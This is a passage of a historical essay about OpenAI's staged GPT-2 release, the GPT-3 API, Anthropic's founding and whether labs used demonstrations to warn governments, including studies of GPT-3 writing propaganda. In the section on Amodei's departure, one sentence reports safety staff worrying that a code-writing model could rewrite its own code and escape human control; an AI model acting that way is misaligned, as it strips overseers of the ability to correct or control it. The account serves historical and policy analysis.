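The delay did produce some research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes partnerships with four institutions that studied the larger models before the public could use them.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article from its opening paragraphs. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's continuations credible, compared with 83% for real articles. But these were again chosen samples, the most readable three or four out of every 20. In a follow-up study, a script rather than a person screened the samples. Readers gave text from the three larger models average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and often explained away mistakes they had noticed.

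OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the fourth model because that model improved only slightly on the third. The third, released in August, had brought a bigger gain. This way of deciding is slightly worrying, because a lab that compares each model only with the last one could justify releasing almost anything if each step were small enough.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to write propaganda. They trained copies of it on writings by white supremacists, jihadists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists, then had each copy complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The completions mostly matched the ideology of the source texts, though one from the white supremacist copy called for the destruction of Christianity. The experiment showed that GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda, but it did not show that extremists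 lacked material.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody doing it, and those people didn't seem to know much about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues believed that the media attention in February had prompted this talk, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's announcement may therefore have given a few people the idea of misusing the model. However, OpenAI couldn't see what well-funded groups were doing in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

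These findings don't show whether the delay was useful. If almost nobody tried to misuse the smaller models, OpenAI may have worried too much, or the smaller models may not have been good enough to be worth misusing.

Machine-written text was hard to detect reliably. By November OpenAI had a detector that was right about 95% of the time in tests where half the texts were written by humans. On a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was wrong about 5% of each kind would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. More than four-fifths of the flagged posts would be human-written. In August OpenAI had said that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Text from larger models was also harder to detect than text from smaller ones.

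OpenAI's partners had to send it their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them, and it could refuse permission to publish on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues don't mention any refusals, and the Middlebury findings were unflattering. Still, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral body choose who gets early access to a model, partly so that testers wouldn't seem to risk losing access by sharing embarrassing results.

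### The students who copied GPT-2

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full-sized GPT-2. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it, with free access to Google's chips. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

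Leahy changed his mind about publishing his copy of GPT-2 after talking to other researchers. By then OpenAI had also helped him establish that the copy was poor. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109, worse than the record GPT-2 had beaten. In an *Addendum*, Leahy said that its text generation was probably less dangerous than that of even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still did not publish it, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would undermine his argument for caution.

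Leahy had as much hardware as OpenAI and had matched his code to the published paper as closely as he could, but he didn't have all the details of OpenAI's training. So withholding the code made copying harder, though not for long. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-sized copy that performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They had no experience with language models, but they adapted the code for Grover, a similar system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided.

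In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model offered little security. They also thought large language models were the best tools for spotting machine-written text, so releasing one would help people detect it.

By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released its own full version on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), more than two months after the public could download the students' copy. OpenAI said it was sticking to its plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release. That makes sense if the point was to set a precedent, but the delay offered very little protection by that stage.

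Outside opinion was mixed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging the release hadn't been very useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### What rivals could learn without the model

A spammer needs the model itself, but a company with plenty of chips and researchers mostly needs to know that building one is worth the money. OpenAI publicly gave companies that information in February, when it said that GPT-2 was a much larger version of GPT and that it expected more computing and data to improve results further. Zelikman noticed that performance didn't seem to be levelling off. By August, Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's.

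Howard wrote that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved. He meant this as a reason to take GPT-2 seriously, but it is also a good reason to worry about announcing it. If he was right, OpenAI published the most valuable part of its work when it showed what GPT-2 could do. The full model, which it withheld, was the part a serious competitor could most easily reproduce.

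Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources. That was sensible if the worry was spam. But the companies that could join a race to AGI had far more skill and resources, so the policy mostly slowed down people who weren't competitors.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have worried at the time that announcing GPT-2 could feed a race. The announcement quoted the Charter's prediction that safety concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less, but it didn't mention the Charter's worry about a race. OpenAI even treated slower AI progress as a drawback, arguing that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing the whole field.

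Other labs might have scaled up their models without the announcement. OpenAI wasn't the first to suggest that more data and computing would help, and Nvidia had its own reasons to train very large models. The announcement may also have made some developers more careful. The Allen Institute, the software company Hugging Face and the start-up AI21 all held back larger models that year, and some of their researchers discussed the risks with OpenAI. Askell and colleagues had argued that trust between developers could help prevent a careless race, and these conversations presumably built a little trust. But OpenAI admitted that it was often hard even to find out who was copying GPT-2.

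To avoid informing its rivals, OpenAI would have had to keep quiet, perhaps briefing a few officials and security researchers in private. The public would then have had no warning, and according to Howard, people hadn't listened to warnings that came without a demonstration.

### Two later accounts

Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, one of its main competitors. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back at GPT-2 as the work of "wild-eyed technologists" who had made very confident claims about safety, policy and the future. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his main conclusion, that people who understand a technology can often predict what will go wrong but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. Clark thought this was a big problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify present policies, especially since governments rarely give up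 powers. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI more systematically.

He had been right that language models would eventually be good enough to misuse. But Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model as capable as GPT-2 for about $20, and that much larger ones were freely available.

Clark's essay suggests that he had believed his warning and was a bit embarrassed by it. He probably wouldn't have admitted to a publicity stunt, but he had no obvious need to criticise his own judgement either. He was a little hard on himself, since OpenAI had said from the start that it wasn't sure it was doing the right thing.

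In March 2025 OpenAI gave a different explanation, saying it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it had expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which made practising on weaker systems seem like the only way to prepare. It now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan reports that he wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps was an early version of the approach OpenAI was now recommending. He feared that OpenAI was making past caution look foolish so that people would need overwhelming evidence of danger to delay a future release.

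The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's announcement was about spam, fake news and impersonation, and didn't mention a sudden jump to AGI. Clark talked that August about preparing for AGI, but a field needs practice whether AGI comes suddenly or gradually. Brundage's account slightly oversimplifies what happened, though. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it adopted the staged release in May, after three months of criticism.

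Brundage was defending his own work, and OpenAI in 2025 had products to sell and an interest in making its earlier caution look outdated. But neither suggested that the caution had been fake.

### Can the two motives be separated?

Calling a program dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, so the headlines would have been much the same whether OpenAI wanted to warn people or to get publicity. Actions that served only one of those purposes are better evidence of what it wanted.

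OpenAI did several things that make little sense as publicity. It predicted in its Charter, ten months before GPT-2, that it would publish less for safety reasons. It gave Brundage, who had led a well-known report on malicious uses of AI, a central role in the decision. After most reporters had lost interest, it spent months negotiating contracts and reading unpleasant forums, then published findings that made GPT-2 look less dangerous than the headlines had. It eventually released the full model for free, whereas it sold access to the next one. The announcement also annoyed many of the language researchers whose admiration would have helped most with hiring.

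But OpenAI did hope to gain from the attention. It ended both its February and November announcements by telling readers that it was hiring. It was also looking for a lot of money. It announced its capped-profit company less than four weeks after GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Nadella later testified that OpenAI's language models were part of the reason. No published document connects the GPT-2 announcement with the search for investors. The founders' emails, though useful on Dota, are little help here because most were to or from Musk, who had left the board a year earlier.

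The worry about misuse was very probably sincere, at least among the policy staff. They also wanted attention, because the warning could only work if people heard it. It is unknown how much OpenAI's leaders valued that attention for its effect on investors and recruits. Seven people signed the February post, including Clark, Brundage and Sutskever, and they may have had different reasons.

The early access OpenAI gave journalists is the hardest part of the announcement to explain as a warning. OpenAI could have given Gardner and a few other language researchers the same demonstration under the same embargo. The public would still have heard the warning, and reporters would have had independent researchers to ask how dangerous GPT-2 was.

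## What changed when GPT-3 was for sale?

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 for anyone to download, but has never done the same with GPT-3. In June 2020 it began letting selected people use GPT-3 over the internet, with plans to charge them, and their demonstrations made the model famous.

### From a paper to a product

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020 with little publicity. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it on much more text using roughly the same method. MIT Technology Review (2021) wrote that GPT-3 did nothing really new but showed that "size can be everything".

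GPT-3's extra size made it far more practical for a user to give a model a new task by typing a few examples. If a user typed three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, GPT-3 would translate the fourth, because a French translation was the likeliest continuation. Nobody had to retrain GPT-3 for each task, so OpenAI could sell the same model for thousands of purposes.

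On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened an application programming interface (API) through which a developer's software could send text to GPT-3 and get a continuation back. The model stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled. The API wasn't a paid service yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) describes a free two-month private trial. But OpenAI (2020) already called the API "a revenue source" in its launch post.

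The publicity came in July from users who posted what they had made with GPT-3. OpenAI had begun "drip-feeding" access to people who asked for it, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. The developer Arram Sabeti published songs, stories and press releases, and wrote that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future". The artist Mario Klingemann typed in a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got back a story about Twitter in Jerome's style. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, asked in plain English for "a button that looks like a watermelon", and GPT-3 wrote the code.

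OpenAI's staff had picked the best samples from GPT-2. With GPT-3, users did the picking, on a much larger scale. Suppose 1,000 people each try 20 prompts, and one result in a hundred is astonishing. People post the 200 astonishing results and few of the other 19,800. The posts are honest, but they are even less typical of the model's output than OpenAI's own samples were.

Each post also advertised GPT-3, because a developer who admired Shameem's watermelon button could join the waiting list for the model that made it. People who admired AlphaGo couldn't buy it. Users also did some of OpenAI's research. The programmer John Carmack called the discovery that GPT-3 could write code "almost accidental" and said it gave him a slight shiver.

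That July, Altman wrote that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model sometimes made very silly mistakes. This was true, and chief executives don't often say it about their first product. He also risked little by saying it, since he had far more applicants than he was letting in, and a company about to start charging has good reason to keep its customers' expectations modest.

OpenAI couldn't control what people posted, and Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, publicly attacked a GPT-3 tweet generator for its offensive output. But the company did decide who got access. Gary Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI's Rubik's cube announcement, asked repeatedly for access and still had none in early August, Synced (2020) reports. Language researchers had similarly complained about not getting access to GPT-2.

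### The Microsoft licence

Microsoft (2020) announced on 22 September that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI's notice the same day (OpenAI, 2020) left out the word "exclusive" and stressed that nothing would change for the API's users. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that exclusivity meant "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Other companies could therefore build on GPT-3's output, but only Microsoft could examine the model's code and put the model into its own products.

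Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute, who had applauded the intention behind the GPT-2 delay, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he didn't begrudge OpenAI becoming more commercial because it had needed to do so to compete with corporate labs.

By March 2021 OpenAI was showcasing GPT-3 mainly through its customers' products. *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers, with GPT-3 generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Most of the post describes what other companies had built and quotes their executives. It ends with a request for developers to help find abilities OpenAI hadn't yet discovered, and a note that OpenAI was hiring.

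### Selling access as a safety measure

In its launch post, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. The revenue would pay for research, safety and policy work. Small companies couldn't afford to run such a large model themselves, so more of them could use it through an API. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse.

The argument that an API makes misuse easier to control is a good one. OpenAI could cut off a spammer who used the GPT-3 API, whereas it couldn't take GPT-2 back from a spammer who had downloaded it. Before a customer could launch an application, OpenAI asked who would use it and how open-ended it was. A program that lets anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt is much easier to abuse than one that summarises customer complaints. OpenAI could also insist on limits, such as shorter outputs or a person checking the text.

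OpenAI also said it would learn from watching real use, and sometimes it did. In 2021 GPT-3 produced sexual material about children through a product from the start-up Latitude, and OpenAI responded by developing automatic filters, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 history of the company. Latitude was an established customer, so reviewing applications in advance hadn't been enough. But if OpenAI had published the model instead of selling access to it, the company might never have learned of the problem and couldn't have done much about it.

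The arrangement's weakness was that OpenAI made money from the customers it policed. Each refusal cost it revenue, and outsiders couldn't check how often it refused. It gave access to some academics, including some at the Middlebury Institute, but it started with very few and had tens of thousands of applicants.

Keeping the model private also delayed free copies for longer than it had with GPT-2. In March 2021 EleutherAI was planning to give away a model of GPT-3's size, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and EleutherAI Foster Open-Source Text Generators* (2021). Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2. By early 2022 EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Meta, formerly Facebook, offered researchers a comparable model of GPT-3's size in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper. The students at Brown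 had matched GPT-2 in six months. Cost probably explains much of the difference, since training a model of GPT-3's size took millions of dollars of computing.

### What rivals did

OpenAI's explanation of the API covers spam, harassment and bias. It doesn't mention competitors, although OpenAI had expressed concern about a competitive race in its Charter. As with GPT-2, rivals could learn a lot without having the model, and through the API even people who would never read the paper could see what GPT-3 could do.

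Outsiders immediately expected rivals to follow. Etzioni predicted a "mine-is-bigger-than-yours model arms race" and said he couldn't wait to see how Google and Amazon would respond, adding "don't forget China". Tech Brew (2020) expected Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses to announce competing models, perhaps within the year.

Etzioni was mostly right. Between April 2021 and April 2022, Huawei, AI21, DeepMind and Google each announced a language model with more parameters than GPT-3, as did Microsoft and Nvidia jointly. Google's had 540 billion. Hao reports that the API's release set off a rush of interest at Google, Facebook and Chinese companies, but that researchers were much keener than their bosses. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, wanted to pool its computing for one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them.

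It is hard to say how much of this was due to the demonstrations. The paper alone would have reached the researchers, and staff who changed labs also brought ideas with them. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models, months before GPT-3 existed. But Hao says that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into them. The API probably mattered more to executives, because it gave them some evidence that people would pay for such a model, though evidently not enough for them to bet their companies on it.

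### Why Amodei's group left

On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. They were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI also announced that Mira Murati would lead research, products and partnerships, partly because of her work on launching the API. In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and the others announced their new company, Anthropic.

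Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Hao reports that he pushed to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once when some colleagues preferred smaller steps. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, describes his position as accelerating AI development while holding back its adoption. The plan, in this account, was to get well ahead of less careful developers and then use the lead to make the model safe before releasing it. On that view, the API was a mistake because it alerted everyone else. According to SuperSummary, some of the safety staff objected for a different reason, because they worried that a model good at writing code might one day rewrite its own code and escape human control.

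Amodei's plan depended on secrecy, but his own team had published much of what a rival would want to know. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues released a paper on what they called scaling laws. They measured a model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next word. They found that, with enough data and computing power, the loss is proportional to N to the power of −0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore cuts the loss by about 16%, and the 117-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should cut it by about 30%. These are modest gains for a great deal of money, but a company could estimate them before it bought the chips.

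People disagree about how far safety explains the departure. In Hao's account, Amodei thought Altman hadn't been open about the Microsoft deal and tended to tell people whatever would win their agreement. Amodei considered this dangerous in someone who might end up in charge of AGI. Hao thinks power was also involved, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. One of those who left told her they felt "on a clock" because the cost of training a competitive model would keep rising. The group distrusted OpenAI's haste but felt it had to move quickly too, and it became another competitor in the industry.

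Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025), gave a more personal account in The Wall Street Journal in March 2026. According to the text in To Vima, the founders of Anthropic left over concerns about safety, but their reasons "also include personal wounds". The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from the language models, and that he felt denied recognition and left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. Hvylya, also drawing on Hagey, describes Altman accusing the Amodeis of plotting against him. When another executive denied knowing anything about it, Altman denied making the accusation, and the Amodeis started shouting.

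Amodei himself has put it more mildly. According to NDTV, he says that he and OpenAI's leaders had different visions, and that it is better to follow your own.

At the 2026 trial, which was mostly about other years, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam described a confrontation with Musk, who wanted to pursue AGI aggressively for fear that another company would get there first. Achiam called this reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk left OpenAI's board more than two years before the API, so Amodei probably didn't invent his dislike of rushing after falling out with Altman.

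Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Click2Houston, 2026). His accusation sounds much like Amodei's complaint in Hao's book, though it concerns events three years later. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher, testified that OpenAI had changed from a research organisation where people talked about AGI safety into a more product-focused one (Big Technology, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*).

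Hao and Hagey differ mainly in emphasis, and both could be right, because whether you trust someone personally is a safety question if you think he alone may soon control the world's most powerful technology.

### Codex and DALL-E 2

In 2021 OpenAI started selling AI that could write code, an ability that had worried its safety staff. Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, powered a programming assistant from Microsoft's GitHub. SuperSummary says Codex became a source of revenue for Microsoft. On OpenAI's own set of 164 short programming problems, Codex solved about 29% at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. That November OpenAI also dropped the waiting list for the GPT-3 API in the countries it served, citing progress on safety.

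OpenAI announced its image generator, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. It started with a small group of users and a long waiting list, and at first it told users not to share realistic images of faces. Once again users filled social media with their best results. Seven weeks later Google showed a similar system, Imagen, but didn't let the public use it. Google must already have been working on Imagen, so DALL-E 2 could have affected only when Google announced it.

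The start-up Stability AI went further on 22 August by publishing Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run without supervision. OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list on 28 September, crediting improvements in its safety systems. It may well have been ready to do so anyway. But by then impatient users were turning to a competitor with fewer safeguards, so the waiting list protected the public less than it had in April and lost OpenAI more users.

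OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers had been able to pay for similar language models for much of that year, but most other people had never tried one.

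## Did labs and researchers stage demonstrations to warn governments?

OpenAI planned to charge for GPT-3, but it gave free access to some researchers in Washington who wanted to know whether the model could write propaganda. They found that it could and published a report. If people at the labs were publicizing their systems to warn governments, there should be many similar cases.

We would expect people giving a deliberate warning to choose an audience that can do something about the danger, tell that audience what to do, and take care not to give anyone the means of causing the harm.

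Microsoft's Eric Horvitz suspected that OpenAI's Dota matches were meant to alarm people, but the audience was mostly video-game fans, and nobody asked them to do anything. The GPT-2 announcement was closer to a warning, since OpenAI withheld the full model and asked governments to monitor AI more systematically.

### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017, four weeks before the first Dota match, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said companies had to race to build AI because a competitor that had it would crush them, and shareholders would punish any company that slowed down alone. So he wanted regulators to make every team pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to continue. He compared this to the Federal Aviation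 Administration's oversight of aircraft makers.

That is a real request, but Musk made it to governors, who can't create federal agencies, and most of the agencies he held up as models are federal. SBS's *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate* reports that he also asked the governors that day to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, a request they could do much more about.

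Musk also had nothing to show the governors, who had to take his word that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be worried. Some politicians there doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development, according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). Musk replied that government should first gain "insight" into the research, but no governor seems to have acted on this.

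Two days before the speech, Musk had been helping Brockman plan the Dota match. He may have seen no conflict between the two, because he argued that no lab could risk slowing down until all were required to. A pause for everyone would also have suited OpenAI, which was afraid of losing to Google. But it would have bound OpenAI too, so the speech is hard to dismiss as salesmanship.

### What Brockman told Congress

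Brockman had a more suitable audience on 26 June 2018, when he testified to two subcommittees of the House science committee. OpenAI had announced its five-a-side Dota program, OpenAI Five, the day before, and he mentioned it almost at once (transcript in House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

Brockman put more weight on a study of computing power. OpenAI had found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. He reported a 300,000-fold increase, which is roughly what that rate produces in just over five years. At the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, the increase would have been 12-fold. Brockman expected the trend to last another five years, and said that nobody could therefore rule out AGI arriving soon. Training runs kept growing, but much more slowly.

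Greg Brockman warned in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, that a military arms race toward AGI would pressure people to use it before they had checked that it was safe. He recommended that governments put more resources into measuring AI progress and lay the foundations for international coordination, starting with the people who did the measuring.

These were modest requests. When Representative Jerry McNerney asked about creating a new agency for AI, Brockman said existing ones were well suited to the work. He suggested that the government set up standard tests and hold competitions. Measurement is a sensible place to start, since officials can't regulate something they don't understand. These measures would also have placed little burden on OpenAI, which was good at winning competitions and might have welcomed more of them.

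Some of Brockman's remarks bear on the labs' other motives. In the written statement he argued that AGI projects would eventually need to combine, and admitted that "today, we are all competing for talent and prestige". When a congressman asked how to train workers for such fast change, he said he didn't think "we have much ability to change the timeline to this technology". If he believed that, he had little reason to worry that OpenAI's publicity would bring AGI closer, although it could still make developers less careful.

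Brockman didn't obviously persuade anyone that AGI might be near. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, told the same hearing that AGI was unlikely for decades, if it came at all. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, also said AGI was decades away, and that her constituents were more concerned about privacy and jobs. She did quote Musk's remark that AI was a greater risk than North Korea, which he had posted on the night of the first Dota match. A little of that night's publicity had therefore reached Congress, though Comstock didn't mention the match.

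Comstock was also introducing a bill that day with instructions on AI for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets measurement standards. Brockman said he was encouraged to hear that people wanted NIST to think about these problems. But Comstock announced the bill before he testified, so it can't have been a response to him, and she described it as supporting AI development, which isn't the same as watching for danger.

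### Telling officials about language models

At the hearing, Brockman cited a language model that had learned from 7,000 books to show that AI now relied less on examples labelled by people. The model was OpenAI's first GPT, released that month, and he did not present it as a danger. His evidence of possible misuse was faked pictures and videos of politicians, made with other people's software.

OpenAI had several chances to brief Congress in public, so it plainly didn't need an audience of gamers to be heard in Washington. In 2016, Brockman told senators in *Statement of Greg Brockman* that their hearing was an important first opportunity to understand AI. Two months before Brockman's House appearance, Clark (2018) addressed another House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, covering ethics, jobs, and the measurement and forecasting of AI. Clark returned in June 2019, four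 months after the GPT-2 announcement, for a hearing on AI's "societal and ethical implications". Much less is public about what OpenAI told officials in private.

The researchers with free access to GPT-3 worked at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), they tested the model on six tasks that a disinformation campaign might need, such as rewriting news stories with a slant and aiming messages at particular groups. GPT-3 was excellent at producing many short variations on a theme. For some of the other tasks, it worked best when a person wrote the instructions and picked the results.

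The researchers also surveyed around 1,700 people about withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The share who opposed sanctions doubled after people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. IFLScience reported that readers found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time.

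CSET's most quotable number, a doubling, is hard to interpret because it could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. People may also change their minds back once they have heard the other side. Researchers later made a better comparison by taking six articles from real covert propaganda campaigns and having GPT-3 write on the same subjects. In that preregistered experiment, which Stanford HAI (2024) summarises, American readers found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as the real ones, so CSET's researchers were right to be concerned.

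CSET's work comes fairly close to a deliberate warning. The researchers wrote for a national security audience, and they advised going after the fake accounts that spread propaganda rather than trying to detect machine-written text. They could show what GPT-3 did without giving it to anyone, because OpenAI still controlled access. One of them, Andrew Lohn, also explained the practical difficulties of using it on a large scale, which suggests he wasn't trying to cause a panic. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them study the model, although it was probably also pleased to see a report call its product "remarkable" and "powerful".

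### A film made for diplomats

*Slaughterbots* is a fictional film, just under eight minutes long, about a future in which cheap weapons choose and kill people by themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from new technology, produced it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell presented it on 13 November 2017 at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on such weapons. Its makers wanted a ban on them, as *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) explains.

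Russell told Gizmodo that he had helped make the film because ministers and military lawyers were stuck arguing about whether a machine could truly make decisions. The film had the right audience and a specific request, and it contained no working technology. It may have given someone an idea, but the idea of a killer drone was already well known.

In her *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham (2018) credits the film with much of the press coverage. Its effect on the diplomats is harder to see. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the call for a ban that week, bringing the total to 22 states. But Brazil and Iraq did so on the day of the screening, and governments don't usually settle their positions on weapons treaties that quickly. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even a politically binding measure, and they could block one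 because the group worked by consensus. The campaigners had wanted at least four weeks of talks in 2018 and got ten days.

The institute released a second film before another Geneva meeting in 2021. Progress was slow. In November 2026, nine years after the first film's clear warning, the states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons, but not to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

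### A warning from drug researchers

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Urbina worked for a small American company that used AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory concerned with chemical weapons had invited the company to speak at a conference about the misuse of new technology, and the researchers realised they had never seriously thought about the subject. When they checked, they found that software meant to help design safe drugs could also propose very poisonous substances, including some known weapons.

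They made none of these substances and left sensitive details out of the paper. A computer's suggestion is a long way from a weapon, because somebody still has to make the substance. The researchers asked for better ethical training, controlled access to such software and a way to report suspected misuse to the authorities.

This case has all three features. Unlike in the labs' showcases, officials made the first contact, and the researchers presented their work first to a room of specialists. The public heard about it only after the researchers had decided what to leave out.

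### Regulate, or compete?

Even officials who believe a warning may draw the wrong conclusion from it. If AI is about to become enormously powerful, a government could restrain its own companies, or it could try to make sure they build such AI first.

Several members of Brockman's audience leaned towards the second. Lamar Smith, who chaired the full committee, compared reports that China was investing $7 billion in AI with the $600 million the Pentagon had spent in 2016. He quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, and said the United States had to accelerate its efforts. Later, Representative Randy Weber asked for a yes or no on whether losing "dominance" in AI would put the country in a really bad spot. Brockman and the other two witnesses said yes.

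In his written statement, he had said that a more adversarial climate for building AGI would probably lead to a worse outcome. His spoken answer doesn't strictly contradict this, but it would have been more useful to a congressman who wanted a bigger research budget.

Musk's argument to the governors has the same problem when the competitors are countries. He thought companies would keep racing until a regulator stopped all of them at once. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so an official who accepted his reasoning might well decide to race. A specific request makes this less likely because it makes the intended conclusion clear, but *Slaughterbots* included one and the great powers mostly ignored it.

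### Private briefings and public shows

A lab that wants to warn officials about a new system can show it to them privately. Officials can then ask about details that nobody should publish, and rival labs learn nothing. But the public can't check what the lab said, and the lab might use the same meeting to ask for money or favourable rules. Officials who hear something frightening in private are also under no pressure to act on it.

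A public demonstration puts some pressure on governments, but it also shows competitors what is possible. Brockman's hearing was a useful compromise, since Persons could disagree with him on the spot and members could question them both. Congress could learn little from a Dota match that it couldn't learn from a private demonstration and the graph of computing power.

Before 2023 the labs rarely asked governments for a specific measure. In the clearest example, DeepMind's representative Sean Legassick told the Geneva meeting in 2017 that the company supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and argued that nobody should use a weapon without human control. Such a ban would not have slowed DeepMind's own research. OpenAI mostly asked governments to measure and monitor AI. Musk's call for a compulsory pause went much further, but he made it in his own name. Altman did not ask the Senate for an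 agency to license the most powerful models until May 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

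## Could labs get money, staff and influence without public demonstrations?

A lab can approach investors and business partners in private, as it can officials. It can show them a system, or show nothing and rely on the reputation of its staff. If labs could get what they needed this way, the need for money and staff doesn't fully explain why DeepMind and OpenAI held public matches.

### Bill Gates's biology exam

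Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged them to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for university credit, without training it specifically for the questions. He chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as memory, according to SHRM's *The Age of AI has Begun*, a reprint of his essay. GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance* reports that he expected the challenge to take OpenAI two or three years.

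OpenAI came back in September with the model it later released as GPT-4. Gates watched the team give it 60 multiple-choice questions, and it got 59 right, when guessing would have got about 15. He called its answers to six open-ended questions outstanding, according to Zee News' *‘The Age of AI Has Begun’*.

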